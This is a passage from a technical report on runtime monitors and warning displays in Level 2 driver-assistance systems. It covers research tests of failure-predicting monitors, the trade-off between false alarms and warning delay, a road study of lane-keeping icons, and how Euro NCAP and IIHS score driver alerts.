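Grewal and colleagues found that five such networks predicted 92 per cent of the failures in the drives with faulty networks, compared with 57 per cent for SelfOracle. The five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and each occupied less than five megabytes. Five copies of a full perception network would need far more computing power. A monitor can also look for disagreement between sensors. If a camera and a radar measure the distance to the nearest object as d₁ and d₂, and s is the usual measurement error, the monitor can raise an alarm when |d₁ − d₂|/s is large.

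The table compares the families against the four points at which an alert can be lost.

| What the monitor measures | Degraded sensors | Object never detected | Object misclassified or discarded | Object recognised too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Yes | Only if it changes much of the image | Rarely | No |
| Confidence or energy | Sometimes | No, because there is no box to score | Yes, if the box survives | No |
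| Distance in feature space | Yes | Only if the whole scene is unusual | Sometimes | No |
| Disagreement between models or sensors | Yes | Yes, if another model or sensor detects it | Yes | Only if one of them detects it sooner |

Checking for disagreement between networks or sensors can detect the widest range of unfamiliar scenes because it adds a second reading of the object itself. The check fails when the networks or sensors share a weakness. Five networks trained on the same images may all miss a person lying in the road, and thick fog can impair camera and lidar together.

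### Tests on recorded roads and in simulated traffic

Recent tests come in two forms. In an open-loop test, researchers replay recorded drives and check whether the monitor flags the frames the driving software got wrong. In a closed-loop test, the driving software controls a simulated car, so an early mistake changes what the cameras record afterwards. None of the tests below put a monitor in a real moving car.

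In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used real road recordings to monitor LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes the network drew were off by more than half a metre on average. They scored monitoring performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

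Monitors that measured only how unusual the features were scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A small network trained on examples of failure, using the same features, reached 0.78. A second such network, given only the finished lane map, reached 0.825, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve its score. Advani and colleagues got a similar result with VAD, a network that plans the car's path. A monitor that used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command reached 0.92, against 0.87 for one that used VAD's internal planning features. Measuring how unusual the camera image was gave almost no information about errors in the plan.

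These scores are useful for sorting frames but a long way from what an alert needs. At its chosen threshold, the best LaneSegNet monitor flagged a third of all frames. (Errors of half a metre were common in this test, so many of those flags were correct.)

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor called RiskMonitor to predict whether a planned path would hit another road user. They tested it with four planning networks on recorded drives from nuScenes. With the alarm threshold set to catch half of the colliding plans, between 47 and 63 per cent of the alarms were correct. For one of those networks, UniAD, 95 per cent of the alarms were correct in a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations. Much of that improvement may come from the test itself, because half of the simulated samples led to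 a collision, leaving few harmless moments for false alarms.

When Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes, UniAD collided in 24 per cent of the simulated scenarios, down from 64 per cent. The drop is good evidence that some predictions come early enough for automatic braking, which doesn't have to wait for a driver to look up.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested their monitor with Baidu's Apollo driving software on motorways and city streets in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. To stop for a stationary object from 72 mph, a driver needs 2.7 seconds' notice plus response time. A 4.2-second warning would therefore leave 1.5 seconds to respond, about the average for attentive drivers in the Leeds experiment, while a 2.8-second warning would leave 0.1 seconds.

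Average warning times also depend on how researchers treat the failures that a monitor misses. If they average only the successful alarms, a monitor that catches only the easy cases looks better than it is. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by giving every missed event a warning time of zero.

The least encouraging result comes from *AutoAgent0* (2026), which compares its own method with a confidence-based monitor. A planning network proposed many paths and scored each one. The monitor classed confidence as low when the scores were spread evenly or the best two were close together, and it slowed the car after three low-confidence updates in a row. On 160 simulated routes full of rare situations, the car's rate of successful completion fell from 63.8 to 46.3 per cent.

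The monitor intervened only after it detected uncertainty in three consecutive updates, or just 0.15 seconds or so at 20 updates a second. On one route with a pedestrian in the lane, it detected some uncertainty, but not for long enough, so it did not intervene and the car hit the pedestrian.

The lower success rate doesn't apply directly to Level 2 systems. A simulated car that stops needlessly may run out of time, but a human driver can dismiss a needless alert and keep driving. The researchers also had reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compared it with, and they ran each route only once. The missed pedestrian is more relevant, because an alert to a driver would have depended on the same three updates.

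*AutoAgent0*'s own method checks each planned path against the output of a separate detector that uses cameras and lidar. Adding this check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, though the car also completed slightly fewer routes. The full method, which can also steer around an obstacle, succeeded on 83 per cent of routes, and on 90 per cent when the simulator supplied perfect information about the scene. The detector's misses and errors therefore caused some of the remaining failures.

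### The price of a quiet monitor

A monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would produce 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. At 5 per cent, the rate for which Cheng and colleagues report their detection results, it would produce 1,800 an hour.

The usual remedy is to wait for several detections in a row. If false detections were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01, which makes 3.6 false alarms an hour. The chance of three would be one in a million, or about one false alarm in 28 hours, and waiting for the third check would add only 0.2 seconds.

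But successive frames are not independent. A car at 72 mph moves about three metres between checks, and a strange shadow or an unusual lorry can stay in view for several seconds. Suppose that 1 per cent of frames still produce a false detection, but that each false detection has a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false detections then arrive in about 36 runs that last a second on average.

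| Detections required in a row | Added delay | False alarms an hour, independent frames | False alarms an hour, linked frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 360 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.04 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | Practically none | 14 |
| 35 | 3.4 s | Practically none | 1 |

When consecutive frames are linked, requiring three flagged frames in a row before warning the driver removes only about a fifth of the false alarms. Reducing them to one an hour requires 35 flagged frames in a row, which delays the warning by 3.4 seconds, during which the car travels nearly 110 metres. That delay would use up most or all of the warning time that Cheng and colleagues measured.

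Longer rules also miss more real failures, because the detections have to be unbroken. If detection lapses for a single frame, the count starts again, as with the pedestrian in *AutoAgent0*. Designers can reduce this problem by averaging the scores, as SelfOracle does, or by using a high threshold to start an alarm and a lower one to end it. *LSRE* (2025) applied the second kind of filter to half an hour of simulated normal driving and cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent, which is close to the 1 per cent used at the start of the calculation.

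Counting false alarms per hour instead of per frame gives a better idea of what a driver would experience. When Xiong and colleagues allowed RiskMonitor one false alarm every 30 seconds, it found 71 to 84 per cent of the collision episodes. At one every two minutes, it found 34 to 54 per cent. They could not measure its performance at one false alarm an hour because they had only about 50 minutes of data.

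Even one false alarm an hour would give many commuters several nuisance alerts a week. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm in ten hours, a tester needs about 30 hours of varied driving with no false alarms. Detection rates at settings a carmaker could accept are therefore largely unknown.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Some false alarms are correct detections of something unfamiliar but harmless. A lorry carrying a fairground ride, or a motorway under an orange sky after a wildfire, may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the car can drive past or through it without difficulty. A car will also crash if it fails to brake for something familiar, such as a grey van parked in the lane on a clear day. Xiong and colleagues cite a survey of runtime monitors by Ferreira and colleagues (2025), which argues that researchers should judge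 monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs, not unusual inputs.

Danger can also arise when perception is working. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines simulated crashes of a planning network called DiffusionDrive. In 95.9 per cent of them, the software had detected the other road user but still hit it. The figure for a second network, SparseDrive, was almost the same. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar images or missed objects might have given no warning in nearly all of these crashes.

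The split depends on the software and the scenarios, which here were planning networks and vehicles on a collision course. The analysis counted a vehicle as detected if the software picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A car at motorway speed covers 35 metres in about a second, so a vehicle could count as detected even if the software found it much too late for a driver to respond. Software can also fail to detect a vehicle at all, as at Williston, where the Tesla's log contains no sign of the trailer.

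The evidence favours monitors that learn from failures over those that measure unfamiliarity. However, they can learn only from failures that somebody has already recorded or simulated. Cheng and colleagues try to reduce this limitation by searching the simulator for situations that their monitor gets wrong and retraining it on them. In dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this raised a combined measure of detection and precision by up to 13 points more than other ways of choosing the training scenes. The search can still find only situations that the simulator can produce, so a measure of unfamiliarity is worth keeping as a backup, perhaps to make the car slow down or leave a longer gap without sounding an alert.

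### What carmakers have disclosed

The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends that monitors cover the sensor data, the surrounding conditions, the flow of data through the system, the model and its outputs, and that they detect both sudden and slow changes. No public source shows how much of this monitoring any Level 2 car does. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have assessed monitoring methods on research and prototype systems, often against curated test data, and that these methods differ from the coarse status messages in production cars.

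Some cars, including Tesla's, check their sensors for degradation. It is not publicly known whether any Level 2 car also compares the scene with its training data, runs several networks side by side, or predicts its own errors, or what a car does with the resulting signal. The software could alert the driver, lower the speed, or, without the driver noticing, save the images for engineers to examine later.

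Carmakers have commercial reasons to keep such monitors secret, so the lack of published detail is not evidence that they have none. But without that detail, a driver, or an investigator without access to the logs, cannot tell whether a car gave no warning because its monitor judged the scene to be normal or because it has no monitor. Many production cars do show something much simpler, an icon that indicates whether the camera has found the lane markings.

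## A road study of whether lane-keeping displays report lost lane markings

The lane icon is one of the few indications drivers get of whether the car's camera can see the road. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, a preprint from October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared the data behind that icon with two other signals in 13 car models, without access to any manufacturer's software. They estimate that the cars reported the lane as "not detected" in only 47 per cent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. Lane keeping is only one part of a Level 2 system, so this figure doesn't measure how well whole systems warn their drivers. It also depends heavily on how much one trusts the independent camera system the researchers used for comparison.

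### What the icon means

According to Honda's *How to Activate LKAS*, white lines appear on the instrument panel when the car detects lane lines, and green lines appear when the system starts to operate. Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)* describes a lane display that is grey or white on standby and green while the car is helping to steer. If the conditions for steering are no longer met, a buzzer "may sound".

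A blank icon can have several causes. According to Volvo Cars' *Display mode for lane assistance*, the lines in the symbol go out when the car can't detect the lane, the car is moving too slowly or the road is too narrow. Yang and colleagues measured whether the car reported a lost lane, but not whether drivers noticed.

### Three signals and no known truth

The researchers had no second-by-second record of whether the markings were perceivable, and they could not access the factory camera's view. They therefore used three imperfect signs of trouble. Two came from the CAN bus, the network on which a car's electronic units exchange messages. The third came from a separate windscreen camera running openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software.

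| Signal | Source | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed status | CAN bus | The status reads "not detected" |
| Independent confidence | openpilot | Confidence in the lane line falls below 50% |
| Driver's steering | CAN bus | Within 3 seconds, the driver's torque on the wheel exceeds that vehicle's 95th percentile |

"Displayed status" is a slightly inaccurate name for the first signal, because only Toyota and Lexus cars broadcast the state of the display itself. Hyundai cars broadcast a confidence level from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 0 as "not detected". For Honda cars, they had a continuous probability and set the threshold at 0.5. They did not film the dashboards, so they had to infer what the driver saw in the Hyundai and Honda cars.

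### Estimating errors from agreement

The researchers' method, CANDID-LKA, is based on a latent-class model, which treats the truth as a hidden state and estimates each signal's errors from how often the signals agree. Hui and Walter introduced this approach in 1980 for medical tests with no perfect test to check them against. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the same formula for three diagnostic tests.

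Here the hidden state is whether the markings were degraded, meaning hard to perceive, in a given second. Let π be the share of degraded seconds. Each signal k has a sensitivity Seₖ, the share of degraded seconds in which it shows trouble, and a specificity Spₖ, the share of good seconds in which it doesn't. If sₖ is 1 when signal k shows trouble and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern s is

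Pr(s) = π × ∏ₖ Seₖ^(sₖ) (1 − Seₖ)^(1 − sₖ) + (1 − π) × ∏ₖ (1 − Spₖ)^(sₖ) Spₖ^(1 − sₖ)

The first half is the chance that the one-second interval is degraded and produces this pattern, and the other half is the chance that it is good and produces the same pattern. Multiplying the signals' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent. Among degraded intervals, the factory system must be equally likely to miss the problem whether or not openpilot misses it.

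In one pattern, the display reads "detected", openpilot's confidence is low and the driver doesn't steer hard. Using the estimates for all makes together, degraded seconds with this pattern make up 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 3.9 per cent, of all seconds. Good seconds with this pattern make up 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.7 per cent. Under the model, the pattern should therefore occur in 4.6 per cent of all seconds, and about 85 per cent of those should be degraded.

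A computer finds the estimates by starting with guessed error rates and calculating how likely each pattern is to come from a degraded second. It then uses these probabilities to recalculate the rates, and repeats both steps until the rates settle. Yang and colleagues ran this procedure from ten random starting points.

Three yes-or-no signals can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven free numbers. The model has seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. Estimating them uses all seven numbers, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent.

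### The OpenLKA recordings

The recordings come from a public dataset described in *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), which covers 389 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three drivers collected 323 of those hours in rental cars, mostly around Tampa, Florida, using lane keeping whenever they could. The windscreen device recorded passively, so the factory system did the steering. Users of comma.ai devices contributed the other 66 hours, from more than 30 states, provinces and territories.

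GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, labelled the weather, the lighting and how worn the lane markings were. The team checked 2,000 images by hand and found the labels more than 94 per cent accurate. The model tended to rate conditions as worse than people did.

Yang and colleagues used OpenLKA-Failure, a subset of difficult driving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected this subset in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* by looking for cars that strayed more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre or whose lane keeping disengaged.

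Of the subset's 41 models, only 16 broadcast a status that the researchers could decode. They dropped three of those because the Toyota Corolla's files were too coarse, they couldn't decode the Honda Civic's left-line status, and the Toyota Alphard's status never changed. If the Alphard's display stays the same whatever the camera sees, leaving it out makes the overall result look better than it should. But the researchers may have decoded the wrong message.

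The study excluded seconds in which the car was changing lanes or moving at 3 metres per second or less. That left 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours, on 89 routes.

### How often the cars reported a lost lane

The model classed 13 per cent of seconds as degraded. The displayed status had a sensitivity of 0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.62), while openpilot's low confidence had a sensitivity of 0.80.

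| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Driving time | 4.6 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Degraded seconds reported as "not detected" | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Good seconds also reported as "not detected" | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| Low-confidence episodes never reported | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per driving hour | 271 | 209 | 37 |

An episode is a stretch of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays low. In half of these episodes across all makes, the status never read "not detected". In the other half, the median delay before it did was zero seconds, so missing reports were more common than late ones. Some of the immediate reports may be coincidences, because Toyota's status also read "not detected" in a quarter of the good seconds. It would often have read that way at the start of an episode even if it had no connection with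 visibility.

The high rate of reports in good seconds also limits what a driver can learn from a report. Of 10,000 seconds like those in the study, 1,300 would be degraded, and the display would give a report in 611 of them (47 per cent). It would also give a report in 1,392 of the 8,700 good seconds (16 per cent). Only about 30 per cent of the 2,003 reports would therefore fall in degraded seconds.

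On ordinary roads the share would be lower still. If 2 per cent of seconds were degraded (an invented figure) and the display made errors at the same rates, only about 6 per cent of its reports of lost markings would fall in degraded seconds. Drivers would then have some reason to ignore the icon. A "detected" reading is right more often, about 92 per cent of the time in this sample, largely because most seconds are good.

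### Which car, more than which road

If a display tracked how visible the lane markings were, it would read "not detected" more often on worn markings. Hyundai's display read "not detected" in 23 per cent of seconds on faded markings and 14 per cent on clear ones, and Honda's in 9 and 5 per cent. Toyota's showed the opposite pattern, with 21 per cent on faded markings and 31 per cent on clear ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The car model alone predicted the display's status with an AUROC of 0.73. Adding the markings, lighting, speed, traffic and other conditions raised this only to 0.80.

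Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how often the status switches to "not detected" and how quickly it switches back. If λ_loss and λ_rec are those two rates, the long-run share of "not detected" seconds is

p = λ_loss / (λ_loss + λ_rec)

On clear markings, Toyota's share of 31 per cent means that λ_loss is about 0.45 times λ_rec. On faded markings, the status switched to "not detected" 0.95 times as often as on clear ones and switched back 1.57 times as fast. The ratio therefore falls to 0.45 × 0.95 / 1.57, or 0.27, which gives a share of 21 per cent. This drop comes mostly from the faster recovery, although the change in recovery is not statistically significant by itself.

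Toyota's status switched to "not detected" about eight times as often on markings hidden by obstructions such as other vehicles or snow as on clear ones, but the outages on hidden markings lasted about 12 seconds, half as long as those on clear markings. A regulator that looked only at total "not detected" time could therefore misjudge a system.

### The independent camera may be wrong

Both cameras view the same road in the same light, so low sun may make both fail at once. If they miss the same degraded seconds, the model counts those seconds as good because the two signals agree, and it overestimates the sensitivity of both. *MetaBayesDTA* (2022) reports a similar effect in medicine, where dropping the independence assumption for a dementia questionnaire lowered its estimated sensitivity and specificity and improved the model's fit.

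Yang and colleagues couldn't measure the correlation, so they refitted the model with three assumed strengths. They also varied several of their own choices.

| Change to the analysis | Sensitivity, all makes | Sensitivity, Honda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| openpilot threshold lowered to 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| openpilot threshold raised to 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Every fifth second only | 0.49 | 0.95 |
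| Steering window of 2 seconds | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Steering window of 5 seconds | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Correlated errors, 25% of the maximum | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Correlated errors, 50% of the maximum | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Correlated errors, 100% of the maximum | 0.45 | 0.75 |

As the researchers expected, correlation lowered the overall estimate in every case. The estimate fell to 0.39 and then rose to 0.45 at the maximum correlation. Within this range of assumptions, the display still missed at least half of the degraded seconds.

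None of these checks accounts for a correlation between openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering, which seems likely because bends affect both. Drivers steered hard after 27 per cent of silent seconds, against 6 per cent of seconds in which both the display and openpilot detected the lane. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how sharply the road turned. Low confidence and hard steering together may mean only that the car was turning, but the model treats the combination as strong evidence of degraded markings.

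The researchers answer this with a direct count that leaves out the steering signal. Of 4,054 low-confidence seconds, the status read "not detected" in 1,818, or 45 per cent. That is close to the model's 47 per cent, so the steering signal makes little difference to the result. But the direct count uses openpilot's judgement as the truth, and the model nearly does too, because its hidden state follows openpilot's confidence almost exactly.

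In *OpenLKA*, Wang and colleagues call openpilot's lane estimates a practical but inexact substitute for ground truth. They found that openpilot was generally more confident of the lane than the factory systems were. Yang and colleagues' threshold is also fairly strict, since Wang and colleagues already treated confidence below 80 per cent as a problem in the paper that defined the failure subset. Still, a factory camera may sometimes detect a line that openpilot has lost. In those seconds, a "detected" reading would be correct and there would be no silent failure.

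Honda's much better result deserves the most caution. It comes from one car model and 74 minutes of driving. The latent-class model classed about 5 per cent of that time, or less than four minutes, as degraded. The cars also drove different routes, and the Honda sample contained no wet roads. The researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to both Honda's probability and openpilot's, so they were comparing two similar measures, whereas Toyota's status had already passed through whatever rules control its display. Honda's camera may detect that it has lost the lane before the icon shows it. Yang and colleagues say that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of the brand.

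### Silent seconds and movement in the lane

Yang and colleagues call a second "silent" when the status reads "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low. They counted 216 silent seconds per driving hour. In 78 per cent of them, they judged that the driver was in control, usually steering through a sharp turn at low speed. The other 48 per hour worried them more, because they believed the car was keeping itself in the lane.

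The researchers measured how much the car's sideways position varied over the next three seconds. After silent seconds when the driver was not in control, the median standard deviation was 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 when the display and openpilot agreed that the lane was visible. A car drifting steadily to one side with these deviations would move about 42 centimetres in three seconds instead of 15. After adjusting for speed, bends and car model, the researchers found a difference of 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 per cent more variation.

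These positions come from openpilot's reading of the lane lines when it had low confidence in their location. Random position errors with a standard deviation of about 11.5 centimetres could produce the whole unadjusted gap even if the car's actual movement was the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the noise but note that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. This is only partly reassuring, because openpilot's confidence is by definition low in every silent second, including those on clear markings.

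The way the subset was chosen adds to the problem. A clip could qualify because openpilot's position reading was more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre, which can happen when the reading is noisy as well as when the car drifts. The subset may therefore contain more seconds with both low confidence and apparent movement than difficult driving normally would.

It is also unclear how often the car was steering. The researchers counted the driver as not in control when the average torque over three seconds was no higher than that vehicle's median. They checked this threshold against Toyota's log, which records when lane keeping is steering, but could not do the same for Hyundai or Honda. A driver holding the wheel lightly on a straight road would also be counted as not in control.

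The median speed in these seconds was only 36 km/h. ManualsLib's *Driving your vehicle*, a copy of a Hyundai manual, describes lane keeping that steers only above 64 km/h. Honda's *Interior Features* gives a minimum of 45 mph (72 km/h), with a separate traffic-jam function for lower speeds. The driver may therefore have been steering without assistance in some of these seconds. According to the Hyundai manual, the icon also turns white only above 64 km/h, so below that speed the driver would have seen grey lines even when the camera had found the markings.

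The analysis of how cars moved when the driver was not in control is based on only 500 seconds in which the display failed to report lost lane markings. Only 55 of those seconds were on highways, the main setting for many Level 2 systems. The extra variation on highways was 4.0 centimetres, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 7.6. The study is therefore better evidence that displays and an independent camera often disagree than that this disagreement leads cars to wander at motorway speed.

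### What an audit of Level 2 alerts would need

Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators and consumer-rating bodies could use their method, and that it could also test whether cars correctly report when adaptive cruise control and emergency braking are available. Unlike a monitor inside the perception software, the method needs no cooperation from the manufacturer, but outsiders must be able to decode the car's messages, which is a serious limitation. *OpenLKA*, by Wang and colleagues, lists no lane-detection signal for Ford or Kia and no object-detection signal for Toyota.

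An audit of full Level 2 alerts would need an independent reading of the traffic as well as the lane. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver assistance in 99 car models. In 323 of the 749 safety-critical cases they reviewed, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or didn't match it.

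Those 97 cases resemble the silent seconds, except that they involve a vehicle instead of a lane line. Wang and Zhou had no access to the manufacturers' record of which vehicle the system had selected to follow, so they could not tell whether a sensor, the tracker or the controller was responsible, or whether the factory system had missed the vehicle. An auditor would need that record, along with the time and type of every message and chime.

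The driver's behaviour could also provide a signal here. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) uses 221 clips from the same collection. In each clip, two reviewers judged that the driver had taken over mainly for safety. The study counts an alert as successful if it comes before the takeover. Wang and Zhou found that the driver acted before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, usually by less than a tenth of a second. In those cases, an alert triggered by the disengagement would come after the driver had reacted.

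Takeovers have a worse drawback as a reference, because a driver who never notices the hazard never takes over. Wang and Zhou's method partly addresses this problem. They fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over, then measured how much faster the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. Larger differences made disengagement more likely. The measure could flag a dangerous approach whether or not the driver reacted. However, it improved predictions only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.756 to 0.765, and it fails if the sensors never detect the vehicle ahead.

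A fourth signal would also let an auditor test for correlated errors. Four yes-or-no signals supply 15 free numbers and a model with independent errors has nine unknowns, which leaves six for the test. Lidar might be a good fourth signal because low sun affects it less than it affects a camera. Yang and colleagues also propose having people label a sample of scenes, which would test the hidden state directly. They further propose measuring the car's path with high-precision positioning and a lane-level map.

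Finally, the recordings must include ordinary driving. Clips chosen because a driver took over can show how often a system failed to alert, but not how often it alerts for no reason. Wang and Zhou note that counting false alarms per hour requires continuous recordings, including the many hours when nothing happens.

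## Track tests and safety ratings by Euro NCAP, IIHS and insurers

Track testers know what is in the lane because they put it there, whereas the researchers who studied lane-keeping displays on public roads had to infer from three imperfect signals whether the markings were hard to see. In their assessments of Level 2 systems, Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US give far more weight to keeping drivers attentive than to alerts about a system's limits. In principle, a car could get Euro NCAP's top grade for assisted driving without earning any of the points for such alerts.

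### Staging a failure

To provoke a failure to warn, a tester needs a scene at or just beyond the system's limits, such as a bend slightly too tight for the steering or a stationary car that comes into view late. Using a soft dummy as the stationary car prevents damage if the test car hits it. Cameras film the instrument panel and microphones record chimes, while other sensors log the car's position and the driver's steering and braking.

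The tester then checks whether any alert came early enough for the driver to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the time to collision is the remaining distance divided by the car's speed, and the stopping-distance formula gives the time the driver has to respond. Suppose the alert comes 60 metres from the obstacle at 80 km/h. The time to collision is 2.7 seconds, but with braking at 6 metres per second squared the driver has only 0.85 seconds to respond. Drivers who were watching the road in the Leeds experiment took 1.49 seconds on average to respond, so a tester could fairly call this alert late.

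The test driver has to keep looking ahead with both hands on the wheel. Otherwise an attention alert may sound just before the car reaches the obstacle, and the recording will make it look as if the car had recognised the scene.

### The scenes and the points

In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the test car approaches a stationary car at 60 to 130 km/h, on a straight road and in a bend, with cruise control and, where possible, lane centring switched on. It also meets slower and braking vehicles, motorcycles, and a pedestrian and a cyclist moving in the same direction. In the cut-out test, the vehicle ahead changes lanes three seconds before it would hit a stationary car, much as happened in the Culver City crash. In another test, the car drives through an S-bend.

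Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) turns the results into a total out of 200 points. Half of the points come from the lower of two scores, one for how well the car assists and one for how well it keeps the driver engaged, so a very capable system can't make up for weak driver monitoring. The other half, Safety Backup, covers blocked sensors, drivers who fall asleep or stop responding, and collision avoidance with the emergency systems switched on. A car needs 160 points for the top grade, "very good".

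The blocked-sensor test comes closest to the failures in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving. While the system is steering at 30 km/h or less, the tester covers one sensor. If the system switches off within two minutes, the car earns eight of the ten points for this part, plus the other two if it displays a visual warning within five minutes of the sensor being covered. A car that displays the warning but keeps steering normally gets no points, unless the manufacturer has declared that the system works equally well without that sensor and a further test confirms it. For cameras and lidar, the tester repeats the procedure with half the view covered.

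Euro NCAP is right to put switching off first, since a system shouldn't steer when it can't detect the road. But two minutes is a long time, enough for a car at 120 km/h to cover four kilometres. In the Mountain View crash, the driver had 5.9 seconds between the steering error and the impact. A cover is also a sudden and obvious obstruction, whereas haze thickens gradually. None of the traffic scenes requires fog, low sun or worn lane markings.

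The table separates the points for monitoring the driver from the points for alerts about the system or the road.

| What earns the points | Points available |
|---|---|
| Detecting hands off the wheel and distraction | 25 |
| Responding to a driver who is asleep or unresponsive | 25 |
| Always showing which assistance is on | 20 |
| Signalling that the level of assistance has changed | 5 |
| Refusing to start, or switching off, with a blocked sensor | 20 |
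| Displaying a message about the blocked sensor | 5 |
| Collision warning when the car fails to avoid the obstacle | About 6 at most |
| Lane departure warning when the car fails to stay in lane | 10 at most |

The last two rows give partial credit, because a car that avoids the collision or stays in its lane earns more. That leaves ten points for announcing a change in assistance or a blocked sensor, compared with 50 for monitoring the driver. A car that lost only those ten points would score 190.

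Euro NCAP awards up to five points for how a system signals changes in assistance. The test driver must stay attentive, so that an attention alert can't earn the points. Half the points are for a change in the main status indicator, and the other half are for a sound or vibration when assistance drops. The sound or vibration is more noticeable, but it counts for little more than 1 per cent of the grade.

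The collision warning gets partial credit if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before impact. Even at 60 km/h, the lowest speed in the stationary-car test, a driver warned 1.5 seconds ahead would have to respond within about 0.1 seconds to stop in time, but the fastest driver in BMW's road test took 0.42 seconds. The warning might still help the driver slow down before impact or steer round the obstacle.

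The distraction rules also have a weakness when the car fails to detect something. A manufacturer may let drivers look away for longer before an attention alert when assistance is on, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3. In that case, the timing must depend on the situation, such as whether a pedestrian is nearby or the car is within about three seconds of hitting a vehicle ahead. This is a sensible way to reduce nuisance alerts, but a car that has failed to detect the pedestrian may also apply the longer limit, so one missed detection could both prevent a collision warning and delay the attention alert.

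Euro NCAP publishes these grades separately from its star rating but has linked the two since 2026. A car with a Level 2 system must earn at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half the points for how easily the driver can steer against the system, or it gets no driver-monitoring points in the star rating. Euro NCAP applies no such penalty when a system fails to announce a limit. This fits Euro NCAP's stated aim of emphasising driver monitoring more in 2026.

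The results reported in the press come from the earlier rules. According to GB News' *The new rules aim to assess how vehicles deal with real-life scenarios*, the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X scored highly, while the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 were "wanting in other areas". A high overall grade does not show that a car announces its limits well, for the same reason that a score of 190 would not.

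### What IIHS rates

The American ratings are narrower. IIHS regards Level 2 assistance as a convenience feature with no proven safety benefit, and rates whether its safeguards keep the driver involved. It assesses driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, lane changes, how cruise control resumes after a stop, whether drivers can steer along with the system, and whether the system works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off. None of these criteria covers alerts about the road or about the system reaching a limit.

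In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of partial driving automation safeguards, covering 14 systems from nine manufacturers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (InsuranceNewsNet, 2024). The timing of attention alerts varied widely. A hands-on Nissan system gave audible and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged and pulsed the brakes after about 21 seconds (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). Seven systems did not give both an audible and a visual alert within 15 seconds. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall, according to Autobody News, so their ratings don't show whether the recall update worked.

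IIHS can defend leaving alerts about the road scene out of its safeguard ratings. It can test attention alerts in any car on any clear road, and in many of the Autopilot crashes the hazard was visible for several seconds to anyone looking. But drivers who know about the ratings could easily take a "good" safeguard rating to mean that the car will warn them about hazards.

### Three cars on country roads

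German insurers, by contrast, looked for failures. *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (Kühn, Bende and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the insurers' accident research body, UDV, with partners in Austria and Switzerland. Test drivers took three unnamed electric cars round a 232-kilometre circuit of Lake Constance, two-thirds of it on rural roads. They said "trigger" whenever they had to intervene, the system failed, or they would have driven differently themselves, and then rated how critical the situation had been from 0 to 10.

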